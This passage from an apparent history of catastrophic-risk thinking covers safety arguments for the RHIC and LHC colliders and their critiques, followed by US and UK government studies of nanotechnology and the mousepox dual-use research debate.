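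Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of what could kill people from the debate over which futures are worth wanting. Nearly all of Bostrom's "bangs" would then stay on the list regardless of anyone's views on posthumans. Anyone who wanted to add the failure to become posthuman would first have to argue that it belongs there.

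## Particle colliders and the problem of very small probabilities

Bostrom ranked a physics experiment going wrong eighth on his list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. When he published the list, people had already been arguing for three years about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that fires two beams of gold nuclei at each other at nearly the speed of light. In 1999 physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island were about to start the machine, hoping to free the quarks that are normally confined inside protons and neutrons.

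*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on collider safety, traces the alarm to the letters page of *Scientific American*, where Walter Wagner asked whether RHIC might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the machine might make strangelets, small lumps of a new kind of matter. He called a disaster from them "not plausible", but in July 1999 the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

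John Marburger, the laboratory's director, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. Three others at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote their own analysis. All seven thought the machine was safe. The hard questions were how small a chance of destroying the world must be before people may ignore it, and how anyone can show that it is that small.

### Black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets

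Wagner feared that a collision could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, deliberately overestimated this danger by supposing that all the energy of a collision ended up in the smallest possible space, and the result still fell short of a black hole by a factor of 10²². The review added that total energy is a poor guide to danger, since a bat hitting a fastball involves far more energy than a particle collision. The estimate assumed ordinary gravity, but in some later theories space has extra dimensions and gravity is much stronger at very short distances. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's reply to Wagner.

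Vacuum decay would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough disturbance might tip a tiny region into a lower one. That region would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including distant galaxies.

The reviewers spent most of their effort on strangelets, which are hypothetical small lumps of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, up and down. Strange matter would contain a third, the strange quark, and in 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A negatively charged strangelet made at RHIC would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus, which would make the strangelet positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and attract another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders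 destroy our planet?*, calculated that the Earth might end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because electrons would surround it as they do an ordinary nucleus.

Four things would have to be true for this to happen:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk. Calculations suggest that it probably isn't, and searches have found none.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, even though surface effects should make them less stable than large ones.
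- The most stable lumps have a negative charge, although theory strongly favours a positive one.
- A collision can produce one. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so physicists compared this to making an ice cube in a furnace.

Jaffe and colleagues put a number on the last step. They considered a strangelet as heavy as 20 protons, with a charge of −1, which would need 22 strange quarks. A pair of particles sticks together in roughly every collision. Data from an older accelerator suggested that each further proton or neutron makes the lump 50 times less likely, and they assumed that each strange quark makes it another five times less likely. Hence:

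(1/50)¹⁸ × (1/5)²² ≈ 1 in 10⁴⁶ collisions

RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its ten-year life, so the estimated chance of making even one such strangelet was about 2 in 10³⁵.

### What cosmic rays could show

A calculation like this is only as reliable as the theory behind it. As the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson wrote in *Nature*, "The word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough". Both groups therefore looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei that have been hitting other matter at enormous speeds for billions of years. If such collisions were dangerous, astronomers should be able to see the damage.

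The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this argument in 1983, when Brookhaven first proposed RHIC. They calculated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe from which vacuum decay could already have reached us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives a chance of at most 2 in 10³⁶ that RHIC would cause vacuum decay. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so counting only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold raises the limit to 2 in 10²⁶.

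To assess the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked at the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to protect it. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

But the comparison has a gap. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it produces keeps moving forward very fast, and a fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop and start to grow. At RHIC the two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might be almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that strangelets would be a million times less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC. The resulting limit depends on which collisions can make a strangelet:

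| Collisions that can make a strangelet | Number on the Moon so far | Equivalent number at RHIC | Largest possible risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at the energy of older accelerators | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold with iron, at the energy of older accelerators | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron with iron, only at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
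| Gold with iron, only at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | No limit |

They took the first row most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. If strangelets came only from the centre of a collision and always at rest, none would survive on the Moon and no row would apply.

Dar and colleagues made that pessimistic assumption and looked for natural collisions more like RHIC's. Occasionally two cosmic rays meet head-on in space, and any strangelet they make would drift slowly until a new star swept it up. The star would then turn into strange matter in an explosion much like a supernova. Let p be the chance that one collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. By their estimate, the gas that forms a star like the Sun would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets, so a typical galaxy would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year. Astronomers see fewer than about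 five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and would have noticed an additional 50% with a completely different cause. So p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which limits the risk to 1 in 500 million a year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years.

This argument does not cover a strangelet that lasts only a second. One made at RHIC would have time to come to rest nearby and start growing, but one made in space would decay long before a star could form around it. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further cases in which the limits would not hold. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no completely satisfactory limit could come from observation alone, and said they relied mainly on basic physics. They also pointed out that an assumption that undermines a limit does not make strangelets any more likely.

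### Kent's criticism

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought that both groups had badly misjudged what their limits were worth. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the limits by the world's population to find how many expected deaths they would allow:

1 in 50 million × 6 billion people = 120 deaths

1 in 100,000 × 6 billion people = 60,000 deaths

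Kent argued that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people, which is the average loss when that probability is multiplied by the world's population. His reason was that people making rational decisions usually treat a small chance of a huge loss as no better than the average loss. Nobody would have let Brookhaven start a machine that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Multiplying a probability by a loss is the ordinary way to compare risks of different sizes, although De Rújula did not have to accept Kent's standard.

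Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar and colleagues had said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their upper limit on the risk allowed a chance of about 63 per cent that the Earth would be destroyed in that time. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues had described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed these remarks and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the American government had approved the experiments based partly on the original version. Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

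In a 2015 note, Kent added that even the revised limits from the Moon are rather generous. They are set at the level of risk at which the Moon would, on average, have suffered one fatal strangelet so far. At that level it would still have a 37 per cent chance of suffering none, so its survival is hardly surprising. The limits would have to be three times as high for the chance of survival to fall below 5 per cent.

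Kent's figure of 120 deaths was an upper limit on how many people RHIC would kill on average, not an estimate. He accepted that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right. If astronomers had evidence from twice as many collisions in space, the limit would fall to 60, though RHIC would be no safer. But physicists had told the public that such limits were reassuring by themselves, so it was reasonable to ask whether anyone would run the collider if the risk were really that high.

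Hardly anyone had previously considered what level of risk would be acceptable. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the first atomic test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the theory at Los Alamos, believed Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

Kent looked instead at British rules on radioactive waste, which required a risk below one in a million a year for accidents that might kill about five people, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to a disaster that kills all six billion people gives a maximum risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, two million times stricter than the limit derived from supernovae. Counting the future lives that extinction would prevent, about 10¹⁷ by Kent's estimate, lowers the limit to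 10⁻²² a year.

Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk with that of an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, which is roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway. In any case, the limit from supernovae was about twice the asteroid risk.

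### Rees and Posner

Martin Rees, who had made the 1983 calculation with Hut, discussed colliders in *Our Final Century* (2003), but he was more worried about engineered disease in the hands of a few malicious or careless people. He gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. This was a personal judgement, as Bostrom's 25 per cent had been. The two figures do not conflict, because Rees was estimating the chance of a collapse from which people might recover, while Bostrom counted only permanent losses. Rees's calculation of the danger of vacuum decay came three years before Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, and he made it as an astrophysicist with no transhumanist hopes.

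Richard Posner, a judge who had helped bring economics into the study of law, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments should decide about such experiments by comparing their costs and benefits. Kent had already considered this approach. He thought it might show that a risk was worth taking, but could never show that it was negligible.

To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose a life is worth $1 million, so the deaths of six billion people would cost $6,000 trillion. At a risk of 1 in 500 million a year, the expected loss is $12 million a year. If the collider's discoveries are worth $50 million a year more than it costs to run, it should go ahead. But if the risk is 1 in 10 million a year, the expected loss is $600 million a year and it should not. If the government also counts Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives, then even at the smaller risk the expected loss is $200 trillion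 a year, more than the whole world produces.

A cost-benefit analysis gives a clear answer only to someone who already knows the probability and has decided how much future people count. It is still useful for finding inconsistencies. Posner suggested dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost, to find the probability that the spending implies. A government that spends $6 million a year to prevent a loss of $6,000 trillion is acting as if the risk were one in a billion. Posner also wanted outsiders to examine dangerous research. In 2002, Bostrom had similarly proposed a public watchdog for hazardous experiments.

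### Why our own survival is poor evidence

Bostrom had warned in 2002 that our record of survival may make nature look safer than it is. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, applied this warning to the cosmic-ray argument. If vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, nearly all planets would be lost. Any surviving observers would live on one of the exceptions and would look back on billions of years of safety, just as we do.

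They avoided the problem by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. None of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. But this method does not work for vacuum decay, which would travel at the speed of light, so people would see it destroy a star only at the moment it destroyed them.

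Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often vacuum decay could happen. If it were common, few regions of space would last long enough to form a planet that late. Most observers would live on much older planets, and we would be very unlikely to find ourselves on one as young as ours. For example, if vacuum decay destroyed a given region once in a billion years on average, the chance that the region survived for t billion years would be e⁻ᵗ. That is 0.6 per cent for 5.1 billion years and 0.01 per cent for 9.1 billion, so a region would be 55 times as likely to last until the earlier date. Using an estimate of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters happen less than once in 1.1 billion years.

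They then used this to calculate an upper limit on the risk from colliders. Citing the Brookhaven review, they wrote that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would. That put the risk from colliders at no more than 10⁻¹² a year, which they called "reassuringly small".

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected that the date the Earth formed gives no information about how likely most disasters are. A strangelet cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. If planets are destroyed at a constant rate after they form, one that formed late is as likely as one that formed early to last the few billion years that intelligent life needs. The date matters only if the disaster can also ruin a region before any planet forms there, as vacuum decay would. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent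 and two others for spotting loopholes, and they use the date only for vacuum decay.

Kent also rejected the factor of 1,000, because the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review give a factor of only about ten. The limit would then be 10⁻¹⁰ a year, which allows 0.6 expected deaths a year among six billion people. Even 10⁻¹² is a thousand times the risk he had derived from the rules on radioactive waste.

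### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in the cosmic-ray argument after RHIC had been running for five years. For three researchers at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, this illustrated a more general problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they really mean that it is one in a billion if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

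P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report gives a risk of one in a billion, there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in 1,000. The total is:

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake. Allowing for such mistakes hardly changes the estimate for ordinary risks. If the risk in the report had been 10 per cent, the total would still be about 10 per cent.

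One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. A study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues allow that physics may be more reliable, but physicists also make mistakes of several kinds:

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating it.
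- The theory may be right but the model too simple. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored what one form of lithium would do.
- The sums may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

If the theory is 99.9 per cent likely to be adequate, the model 99 per cent and the calculation 99.9 per cent, the whole argument has a 1.2 per cent chance of being unsound. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to get from cosmic rays to supernovae. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, their argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error, which is far larger than the risk they were trying to measure.

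The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what figure to use, and the result depends almost entirely on it. If the figure is one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the total stays at one in a billion even if the argument is flawed. Most bridges stay up even when the argument for their safety contains an error. The RHIC argument was flawed, and RHIC was still, as far as anyone can tell, harmless. The formula is therefore much better for showing that a tiny published probability is unproven than for finding the real one.

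They answer two objections. The first is that by their reasoning nobody should ever drop a pencil, since no proof that this is harmless can be perfect. They reply that without any plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The second is that their own argument might be flawed. They reply that someone who gives their figure of one in a million only a 10 per cent chance of being right should still put the risk at about one in 10 million, which is a hundred times the report's figure.

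### The Large Hadron Collider

By 2008 CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful collider yet built. *Physics World* reported that Wagner, who had written the letter about RHIC, and Luis Sancho had sued in Hawaii to stop it. CERN had already published one safety study and now published another, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008).

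"Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions" (2008) repeated the argument from cosmic rays with new figures. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth, about 100,000 times the number of collisions that the LHC's two largest detectors were expected to record. The review also dealt with the objection that cosmic rays make fast particles and colliders make slow ones. Most microscopic black holes would carry an electric charge, and a charged one would slow down and stop inside the Earth however fast it started. A neutral one might pass straight through the Earth if a cosmic ray made it, but stay if the LHC made it.

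For neutral black holes they relied on Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking predicted, although no one has observed this. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its charge, since the process that would remove the charge is closely related to evaporation. If it was both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would still be dense enough to stop it. Black holes that grew quickly enough to endanger the Earth would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see such stars. Black holes that grew more slowly would leave the Earth unharmed for billions of years.

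This reasoning is much stronger than the original safety case for RHIC. Each step covers the possibility that the one before it is wrong, and the last depends on the survival of distant stars, so it avoids most of Tegmark and Bostrom's objection. Ord and colleagues praised the study for this. The steps could still share a mistake, because they all use some of the same physics.

Ellis and colleagues also had results from RHIC. The lunar argument had relied on the assumption that collisions between iron nuclei were a fair substitute for collisions between gold nuclei, and on a guess about how fast strangelets would move. RHIC had since collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same model of a hot furnace described both the copper and gold collisions. The particles RHIC produced had a range of speeds at least as broad as the one assumed in the lunar argument. Collisions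 at the LHC would be at least as hot, with protons and neutrons spread more thinly, so they should be even less likely to make strangelets. This was good evidence about the LHC, but physicists had obtained it by running RHIC, which people had also worried about.

Ellis and colleagues left other criticisms unanswered. On vacuum decay, they still argued from the continued existence of the universe, which Tegmark and Bostrom had shown to be weak evidence by itself. Ellis and colleagues also gave no overall probability of disaster and did not say how small it would need to be. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The risk might be that small if his argument is sound, but nobody can be sure enough of an argument with many steps to conclude that the total risk is anywhere near as small.

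Ord and colleagues tried to work out what the safety case would have to show. Suppose people would accept 1,000 expected deaths, already a lot, in exchange for running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a separate argument, and wanted people from outside physics to help with the assessment. The physicists did have some separate arguments, though. Their theoretical reasons for expecting black holes to evaporate, or strangelets to be unstable, would still hold if someone found an error in a calculation about neutron stars.

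Kent had asked for reviewers with no stake in the experiment, but CERN's reviewers in 2008 were less independent than its earlier ones. Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues' *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (2003) had six authors, five of whom worked outside CERN. The 2008 review had five authors, four of whom worked in CERN's own theory division, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the black hole study on which the review relied. The president of CERN's council asked for an independent opinion on both 2008 documents, and a panel of five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, prepared the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. The panel members had not written either document, but they were reporting for a committee of CERN, which wanted to switch the collider on.

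## How governments studied nanotechnology and biotechnology

Adrian Kent had wanted people with no stake in a collider to judge its safety. Governments were well placed to arrange something similar for nanotechnology and biotechnology, because they paid for much of the research. Between 2000 and 2006, officials in Washington and London asked experts what might go wrong, but usually about one technology at a time. They also mostly used the word "nanotechnology" for something other than what Eric Drexler and Bill Joy had in mind.

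### The American initiative

President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate federal research and help American industry compete. The Congressional Research Service (2009) records that Congress first funded it in fiscal year 2001 and increased its funding every year after that. Khushf (2004), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, puts federal spending at $774 million in 2003 and describes a long argument over what the money was for.

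Drexler used "nanotechnology" to mean machines, called assemblers, that would build things molecule by molecule. Many scientists used it for any work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. This broader meaning covers most of chemistry and arguably all of biology, and some researchers redescribed ordinary projects to qualify for nanotechnology funding. In 1999, government advisers promised "unprecedented understanding and control over the fundamental building blocks of all physical things", which resembles Drexler's idea. But only one company, Zyvex, said it was trying to build assemblers.

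The National Science Foundation, which paid for much of this research, held a workshop on the social effects of nanotechnology in September 2000 and published the results in March 2001. The workshop's organisers expected a market worth a trillion dollars a year within 10 to 15 years. The chemist Richard Smalley contributed an essay on the fear of "nanobots", which he thought groundless. According to a later research proposal quoted by Freitas and Merkle, the workshop report "left particular investigations for the future".

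### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, and he was one of the initiative's best-known supporters. In September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that Drexler's assemblers could not work. He began by pointing out how slow a single one would be. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so an assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would need:

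6 × 10²³ ÷ 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years

A trillion assemblers could do the job in ten minutes, which is why Drexler had wanted them to copy themselves.

Smalley's main objection was chemical. An atom pulls on the atoms around it as it forms a bond, so he thought an assembler would have to hold all the nearby atoms at once. Its arms would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough arms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. An arm that gripped an atom firmly might also be unable to let go, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

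Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His tools would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. He also pointed out that living cells already contain programmable molecular machines. The ribosome, which has no fingers of Smalley's kind, builds proteins by joining small molecules in the order that the genes specify.

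Drexler and Smalley exchanged open letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work in water, and that a machine that depends on water cannot make steel or silicon chips. He overstated the need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids. Drexler answered that his factories would need neither enzymes nor water. Khushf quotes Smalley's reply that Drexler was "in a pretend world where atoms go where you want", and Smalley also accused him of frightening children.

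Smalley had shown that one kind of machine could not work, but Drexler said he did not want to build that kind. Drexler had shown only that nature contains machines that make one family of products. Nobody had built a dry, general-purpose machine, and the two men could not settle by letter whether anybody ever would.

If Smalley was right, officials had no replicators of this kind to regulate. But, as with the safety case for colliders, they had to allow for the chance that his argument was wrong.

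### What Congress asked for

In 2003 members of Congress decided to give the initiative a permanent basis in law. InternetNews reported in *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns* that witnesses told the House Science Committee the technology would flourish only if the public's social and ethical concerns were addressed. That April the committee heard from Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute and from Ray Kurzweil. According to Freitas and Merkle, Peterson and Kurzweil then advised on the wording of amendments, one of which drew on the Foresight Guidelines.

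Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reports that committee members added provisions to the bill, including one for a study of "nonhuman intelligence". The House passed it on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's summary of the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. Negotiators from the House and Senate then spent two months on a compromise, which President Bush signed on 3 December.

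The House text of the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* and the final *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) both provided for two studies, one of what was feasible and one of what was safe. The negotiators narrowed the first study and kept most of the second. Freitas and Merkle complained that the final law called only for a study of molecular self-assembly, and others have repeated this, but it is half true.

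| | House bill, May 2003 | Law, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Whether molecular manufacturing is possible and, if so, how soon and with what research | Whether molecular self-assembly is feasible for making materials and devices |
| Safety study | Standards for "safe nanotechnology" | Standards for "responsible development" |
| Topics of the safety study | Replicators, their release into nature, who may develop molecular manufacturing, encryption, defences, "human brain extenders", artificial intelligence | The same, without the question of who may develop molecular manufacturing |
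| Deadline | Three years for feasibility, six for safety | 10 June 2005 for both |

Congress asked for the safety study years earlier than the House had wanted. The list of topics included encryption, probably because someone had suggested encrypting the blueprints of replicators. People who wanted molecular nanotechnology had therefore persuaded Congress to ask about its worst dangers.

Congress also told the initiative to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", and provided for a centre to study nanotechnology's effects on society. But most of the law was about money and competition. It authorised nearly $3.7 billion over four years, including about $25 million, or less than 1 per cent, for the Environmental Protection Agency.

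That autumn, Reynolds wrote about three possible policies: a ban, military-only research, and civilian research under modest regulation. Congress chose civilian research and put off the question of regulation.

### The review of 2006

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, assigned both studies to the committee that was reviewing the whole initiative. The committee published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006).

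Self-assembly means that parts come together by themselves, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice. The 55 or so proteins of a bacterial ribosome also join by themselves in a test tube if the conditions are right. Manufacturers already used such processes to make membranes and simple medical sensors, so the answer to the question in the law was plainly yes. Glenn Reynolds had predicted that answer when he read the wording, writing "Been there, done that" in a comment that Freitas and Merkle quote.

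The committee added that self-assembly alone would not produce anything very complicated, because it has no way to correct mistakes. Suppose that each join between two parts goes wrong once in 10,000 times and that one bad join ruins the product. With 100 joins, 99 per cent of the products work. With 10,000 joins, 37 per cent work, and with 100,000, only about one in 22,000 does. Living cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting parts and throwing out bad ones, which self-assembly alone does not do.

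The committee therefore chose to go beyond the question in the law and consider molecular manufacturing. It said that Drexler's calculations used accepted science but that almost nobody had tested his main ideas by experiment. It compared him to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 worked out how rockets might reach space. This comparison can support either side, since Tsiolkovsky was right but nobody put anything into orbit until 1957.

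Some experiments did give Drexler's ideas some support. Australian scientists had used a very sharp needle to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, which let them place phosphorus atoms exactly where they wanted. This was extremely slow. Chip factories worked much faster, but their wires were 90 nanometres wide. The smallest feature had been halving in size every five years. Eight more halvings would bring it to a third of a nanometre, so the committee thought industry might work at the scale of atoms in about 40 years, though it did not claim that the trend would last that long.

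The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such manufacturing systems. Freitas's calculation of the danger from replicators depended mostly on their efficiency, so if the committee was right, nobody could say how dangerous they would be either. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory, which was sensible for both those who hoped for assemblers and those who feared them.

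In the safety study, by contrast, the National Research Council committee wrote in its chapter on responsible development that its analysis "focused on current EHS research" (environment, health and safety). It noted that ethical questions were not central to its work and that those specific to nanotechnology had not yet "come into focus". The National Research Council's summary of the review contains nothing about replicators, encryption or artificial intelligence, although the committee reprinted Congress's list of those topics in its *Statement of Task*. So if the gravest risks were dropped, that was mostly the committee's doing rather than Congress's.

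### Nanoparticles

British scientists had taken the same approach before the committee did. Prince Charles had expressed concern about grey goo in 2003, and that June the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their working group reported in July 2004. It had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists in building them, so it did not consider them further.

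It raised concerns instead about nanoparticles, extremely small grains and fibres that companies were already making. A material can behave differently in this form partly because it has far more surface for its volume. A solid cube one centimetre across has a surface of 6 square centimetres, but cutting it into cubes 10 nanometres across increases the total to 600 square metres, more than the area of two tennis courts. More of the material can then react with whatever it touches, and the pieces are small enough to get deep into the lungs.

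The British group wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, even when the same substance was familiar in larger pieces. It asked factories and laboratories to treat nanoparticles as hazardous until someone had tested them, and to keep them out of the environment as far as possible. It saw no case for the moratorium that ETC's campaigners had demanded. It also wanted a research programme on toxicity. According to the National Research Council, the government agreed in its first reply that more research was necessary but included no plan for doing it.

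There was little evidence about whether manufactured nanoparticles were harmful. In two experiments, researchers put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats and found toxic effects that differed from those of ordinary soot. But the nanotubes came from different makers and contained different amounts of metal, so it was hard to know what had caused the harm. Toxicologists had published about 100 papers on natural or accidental fine particles for every one on manufactured particles. The American government planned to spend $38.5 million on such research in 2006, about 4 per cent of the initiative's budget. The campaign group Environmental Defense wanted $100 million a year for at least seven years.

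By then, much of what officials called the risks of nanotechnology were familiar industrial hazards. They could seriously harm people, as asbestos had, but they had almost nothing to do with whether humanity would survive.

### Manufacturing without free replicators

"Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, described how manufacturing capacity could keep doubling without free replicators. The paper led the Foresight Institute to revise its Guidelines.

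Suppose a frame holds 1,000 small machines, each bolted in place and able to make only one kind of part. Together they can fill an identical frame in an hour. If every frame does the same, there are a trillion machines after 30 hours, about as many as free replicators would produce at the same speed. But no machine can copy itself, and each gets its power, materials and instructions through the frame, so one that broke loose would stop working.

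This addresses the fear of an accident quite well, but it does much less to prevent deliberate harm, since someone with such a factory could use it to make weapons. Phoenix and Drexler accepted this, but they thought even a determined attacker would have little reason to build free replicators, which would be difficult to design, when other weapons would be easier. They therefore wanted governments to think about the subject in terms of military competition and arms control. Nick Bostrom's fear of deliberate misuse, which he had put at the top of his list, remained largely unaddressed.

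Phoenix co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology with Mike Treder in 2002. Khushf groups it with the Foresight Institute because both wanted molecular manufacturing and hoped to show that people could develop it responsibly. The center held that molecular factories might arrive suddenly and within a couple of decades. Its founders worried about an unstable arms race, the economic shock if almost anything became cheap to make, and governments that might respond with oppressive controls. They favoured a single international programme that would develop the technology first and distribute factories with built-in limits on what they could make.

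That programme would have needed the same trust between rival states that was missing when the United Nations considered the Baruch Plan. The center's list of dangers has held up better than its timetable. Lewis (2009) cites the list to argue that runaway replicators were not the only serious consequence of molecular manufacturing, and perhaps not the main one. He worried more that most people would be unable to earn a living, and he reports Drexler's fear that technology strong enough to suppress terrorism would also let governments suppress dissent.

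Khushf objected to the whole debate. He thought it would be unfortunate if assemblers dominated the discussion, since hardly any scientists were working on them and the ethical questions raised by other scientists' research would get less attention. He still accepted that nanotechnology would probably have radical long-term effects and that people should try to anticipate them. In official reports, the opposite had begun to happen, as ordinary research had crowded out assemblers.

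### Mousepox and dual-use research

Biologists already knew that their replicators were possible. Early in 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had altered the mousepox virus to try to make mice infertile and so control the plagues of mice that damage crops. The altered virus instead killed the mice, including some that vaccination or natural resistance should have protected.

Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which does, so readers asked whether somebody could do the same to smallpox. The scientists had hesitated and consulted officials before publishing. The argument for publishing was that other laboratories might stumble on the same effect and vaccine designers needed to know about it, while the argument against was that an attacker would learn where to look. Both arguments are good, and nobody was responsible for deciding between them.

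In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The US National Academies set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, which discussed the mousepox experiment at length. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), described such work as posing a "dual use dilemma".

Fink's committee identified seven kinds of experiment that it thought should be reviewed before they began, including those that might make a vaccine useless. It did not want to ban any of them. The local committees that already checked recombinant DNA research, a system descended from Asilomar, would do the reviews. Scientists and editors would decide what to publish, and the government would create an advisory board. In 1982 the NIH advisory committee had left biological weapons to the treaty that banned them, but Fink's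 committee of biologists proposed using the same review system to deal with both accidents and misuse.

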